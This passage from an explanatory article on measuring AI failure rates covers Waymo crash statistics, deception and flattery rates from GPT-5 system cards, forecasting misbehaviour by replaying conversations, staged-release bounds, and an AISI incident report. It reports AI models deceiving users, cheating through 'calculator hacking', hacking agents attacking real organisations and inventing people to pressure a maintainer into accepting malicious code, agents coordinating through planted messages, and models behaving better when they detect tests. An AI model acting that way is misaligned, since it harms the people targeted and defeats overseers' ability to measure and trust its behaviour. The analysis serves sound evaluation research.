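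Results for single cities also need careful reading. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, meaning it had none in either city. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same miles in Los Angeles, so that result is unlikely to be due to chance. For Atlanta, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives an expected number of roughly 1.2 serious crashes for human drivers, so average human drivers would have had none about 30% of the time.

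Waymo also pools data from all its software releases, whereas *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires the test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version. Waymo uses the pooled data to judge the service's past effect on road safety, which is reasonable, and relies on a separate safety assessment for new releases. At the 4 million miles a week that CleanTechnica reports, a release would take about 69 weeks to cover 275 million miles. Four weeks without a serious crash would be fairly good evidence that the release does better than human drivers on serious injuries, since human drivers would have about a 3% chance of the same record over that distance.

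Crashes are also unusually easy to count. They leave damage, the cars' sensors record them, and American regulators require companies to report them. But if a dictation system answers a question instead of transcribing it, the text may look normal to anyone who didn't hear the speaker.

### Rates measured on chatbot traffic

Chatbot developers usually count failures in samples of conversations, using another model as the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. In conversations representative of ChatGPT use, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning flagged 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking as deceptive. AEI, an American think tank, reports in an account of the card that the monitor's *precision* (the share of its flags that are correct) was 81% and its sensitivity was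 84%.

AEI gives no sample size, so the interval around 2.1% can't be calculated. It would run from about 1.3% to 3.2% with 1,000 responses, and from 2.0% to 2.2% with 100,000.

The monitor's errors may also hide part of the improvement. If the two rates count flagged responses and the 81% precision was measured on o3, about 0.9% of o3's responses were false alarms. If GPT-5-thinking had the same share of false alarms, its true rate would be about 1.4%, against 4.6% for o3. The reduction would be more than threefold instead of a little over twofold. Precision measured on one model shouldn't be applied to another that fails less often.

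On tests designed to provoke deception, both models did much worse:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The improvement is also larger here, up to almost tenfold. This is unsurprising, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5-thinking to admit when it could not complete a task in similar situations, including those with broken tools or missing images.

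In the same card, test and live results agreed more closely for flattery. From GPT-4o to GPT-5's faster model, flattery fell by 64% in the test and, in early measurements on live traffic, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

### Forecasting a release from old conversations

A team can also use past traffic before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI cuts off a real conversation after one of the user's messages, has the new model write the next reply, and grades it. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on the new model's live traffic to check the forecast from these grades.

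Researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, using GPT-5 to grade them for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the later rates. For misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

Across 60 pairs of forecast and observed rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the rates differ so widely that a forecast can be several times too low and barely affect the correlation. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation. But the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half.

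The worst prediction was for *calculator hacking*, a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behave differently. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

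The inputs also change over time. Misbehaviour rates often varied more within a single release than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may account for some of this. The conversations came only from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and the researchers left out business customers, programmers' tools and chats with attached files, so the rates may be quite different in the excluded conversations.

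Replaying old inputs suits dictation particularly well because most people dictate their next sentence whatever the last transcript looked like, whereas in a chat the user's next message depends on the model's last reply. If the users have agreed to it, the team could run a million recent clips through the old and new versions and compare the transcripts.

OpenAI now publishes forecasts of this kind. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimates, based on conversations with GPT-5.2, that 99.9534% of outputs won't violate its harassment policy, a failure rate of 0.0466%. The last digits mean little, because even if the estimate had used all 1.3 million conversations in the study, chance alone would give an interval from 0.043% to 0.050%. A forecasting error of a factor of five would widen the interval to between 0.009% and 0.23%.

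For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4 traffic. In a separate test of disallowed content, OpenAI traced one of the scores to requests to translate offensive text. Its policies permit such translations, but the grader had counted faithful ones as failures.

### Staged release as a sampling plan

Developers often release a new version to a small share of users first and expand if nothing goes wrong. Each stage is then a zero-failure test on real inputs, except that the team may not see the failures. If somebody detects a share d of all failures, detected failures occur at a rate of dp, and n inputs without a detected failure give

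p ≤ 3/(dn)

The table assumes that the dictation team relies on complaints and that users report 1 failure in 50. The last two columns are for a version that really fails on 0.01% of questions.

| Questions in the stage | Bound if the team detects every failure | Bound from complaints | Failures | Chance of no complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.5% | 1 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.15% | 10 | 82% |
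| 1 million | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 100 | 14% |

A day without complaints from 1% of the traffic, or 100,000 questions, is no stronger evidence than the original 2,000 clean clips. If the team stops the release at the first complaint, an average of 50 failures will already have happened, however low the failure rate is. Delays in reporting add to that number. If complaints take a week to arrive and the team expands the release every day, the new version will reach all users before the first complaint arrives.

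The team can estimate d, the share of failures that users report, from the old version. If that version failed on 100,000 questions a day and drew 2,000 complaints a day, d was about 2%. It could be lower for the new version, because users are less likely to notice an answer added to the end of a long meeting transcript than one that replaces a text message. A random audit gives a better bound because it doesn't depend on whether anybody complains, though complaints are better for finding new kinds of failure.

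If a team has no prior evidence and wants a 90% chance that the next stage will be failure-free, Littlewood and Strigini's formula limits that stage to a ninth of the length of the whole record so far. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes *confidence bootstrapping*, which instead uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate, at each stage, a lower bound on the chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period. The bound rises as safe operation accumulates. This approach seems sensible for failures that must never happen. A dictation team that can tolerate a few wrong transcripts could allow a fixed number of failures per stage and expand faster.

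After an update, a system's earlier record is weaker evidence of its reliability. The same paper describes methods for carrying over evidence from the previous version, but they assume that the change was an improvement. A team that has retrained a language model can't assume this, since a fix for spoken questions could make the system drop spoken answers. The old record can still help the team choose what to test.

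A company can deploy a model to its own staff first. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, then turned the failures into new tests. It reports that better results on these tests were followed by safer behaviour in use. It also began monitoring whole sequences of actions, because a series of individually permitted steps can still lead to a forbidden result. A monitor that checks one step at a time detects none of these failures, however much traffic it checks.

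### Developer figures beside an outside test

*Incident Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which AI agents tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

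Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 4.0% to 14.6%. The rate differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 produced 9 of the 10 in its 43 runs, a rate of 21% with an interval from 10% to 36%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other in its 35 runs, a rate of 2.9% with an interval from 0.07% to 15%.

These intervals understate the uncertainty because they treat the runs as independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity.

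It would be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI's figure is too low by a factor of almost 200, because the two figures measure different things:

| | Harassment forecast | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Seven models, mainly Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Failure | A reply that breaks one content policy | An unsanctioned action against real people or organisations |
| Unit | One reply | One run of many steps |
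| Inputs | Past ChatGPT conversations | One hard challenge on two simulated networks |
| Conditions | No safeguards beyond the model's training | Internet access on, developers' hacking filters off |
| Rate | 0.0466% | 8.2% |

Counting by action instead of by run could by itself reverse the order of the two rates. If each run had contained 1,000 actions, the 19 unsanctioned actions would be 0.016% of the total, about a third of the harassment rate.

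AISI's 21% for Mythos 5 is closer to a p(x) than to an average rate, because the agents faced essentially the same task in every run. A capable model can therefore behave this way quite often in at least one situation, even if its average rate over ordinary chats is low. The figure doesn't measure how often such situations arise in use. AISI deliberately chose permissive conditions, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the result.

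The incident also shows how much an alarm can miss. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and traced it to one run. A review of all 122 runs then found nine more with the same behaviour. If AISI had counted only the run that raised the alarm, it would have reported a rate of 0.8% instead of 8.2%.

A fair comparison of the developer's figures with an outside test would require the same model, failure, unit and safeguards, and preferably the same inputs. Outsiders seldom have access to private conversations, but Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats, were still informative, though weaker. An outside team could use such a collection to check a published rate.

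### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises a share q of test inputs and never fails on those, but fails on the rest as often as in real use. A test of n inputs with no failures then gives an upper bound of 3/((1 − q)n) on the failure rate in real use. If the model recognises 90% of the inputs, 3,000 trials without a failure give the same bound as 300 trials it doesn't recognise. If it recognises all of them, the test gives no bound on the failure rate in real use.

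*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of being tested for alignment in 14% of samples. Even if the model had behaved perfectly in all of these and normally in the rest, its true rate of bad behaviour would be only about 16% higher than the measured rate. The larger worry is that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, which a count of written remarks would miss. Apollo Research concludes that it can't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in its tests than in use.

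Whether recognising a test changed GPT-5's behaviour is harder to establish. AEI describes the model as more prone to deception when it didn't notice the test. Apollo Research found the same pattern when it pooled all its test environments, but it found no consistent link within individual environments and no longer considers the pooled pattern clear evidence. Tasks that look artificial may give the model less reason to deceive, in which case honest behaviour and remarks about testing would occur together even if neither caused the other.

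The evidence of an effect is better for other models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, citing work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3.

Using real inputs is the most direct way to make tests harder for models to recognise. Williams and colleagues found that models given the beginnings of real conversations showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in live traffic, and far less often than in traditional tests. This is harder for agents, because simulated files and tools can reveal the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) collected records of AISI staff using a coding agent for real work, to examine whether the task or the surrounding environment makes a test recognisable. It measures both how often models mention being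 tested and how well they can tell tests from real use when asked. A model could tell them apart when asked and still behave the same in both.

A system can behave differently on tests without reasoning about them. The speech recognisers that left out "Thank you" in the parliamentary recordings had probably learned the quirks of a familiar collection. The dictation team can check for this by having new speakers read some of its test questions and comparing the failure rates on the old and new recordings. For failures at 1 in 10,000, though, the team would need tens of thousands of recordings of each kind to detect even a large difference.
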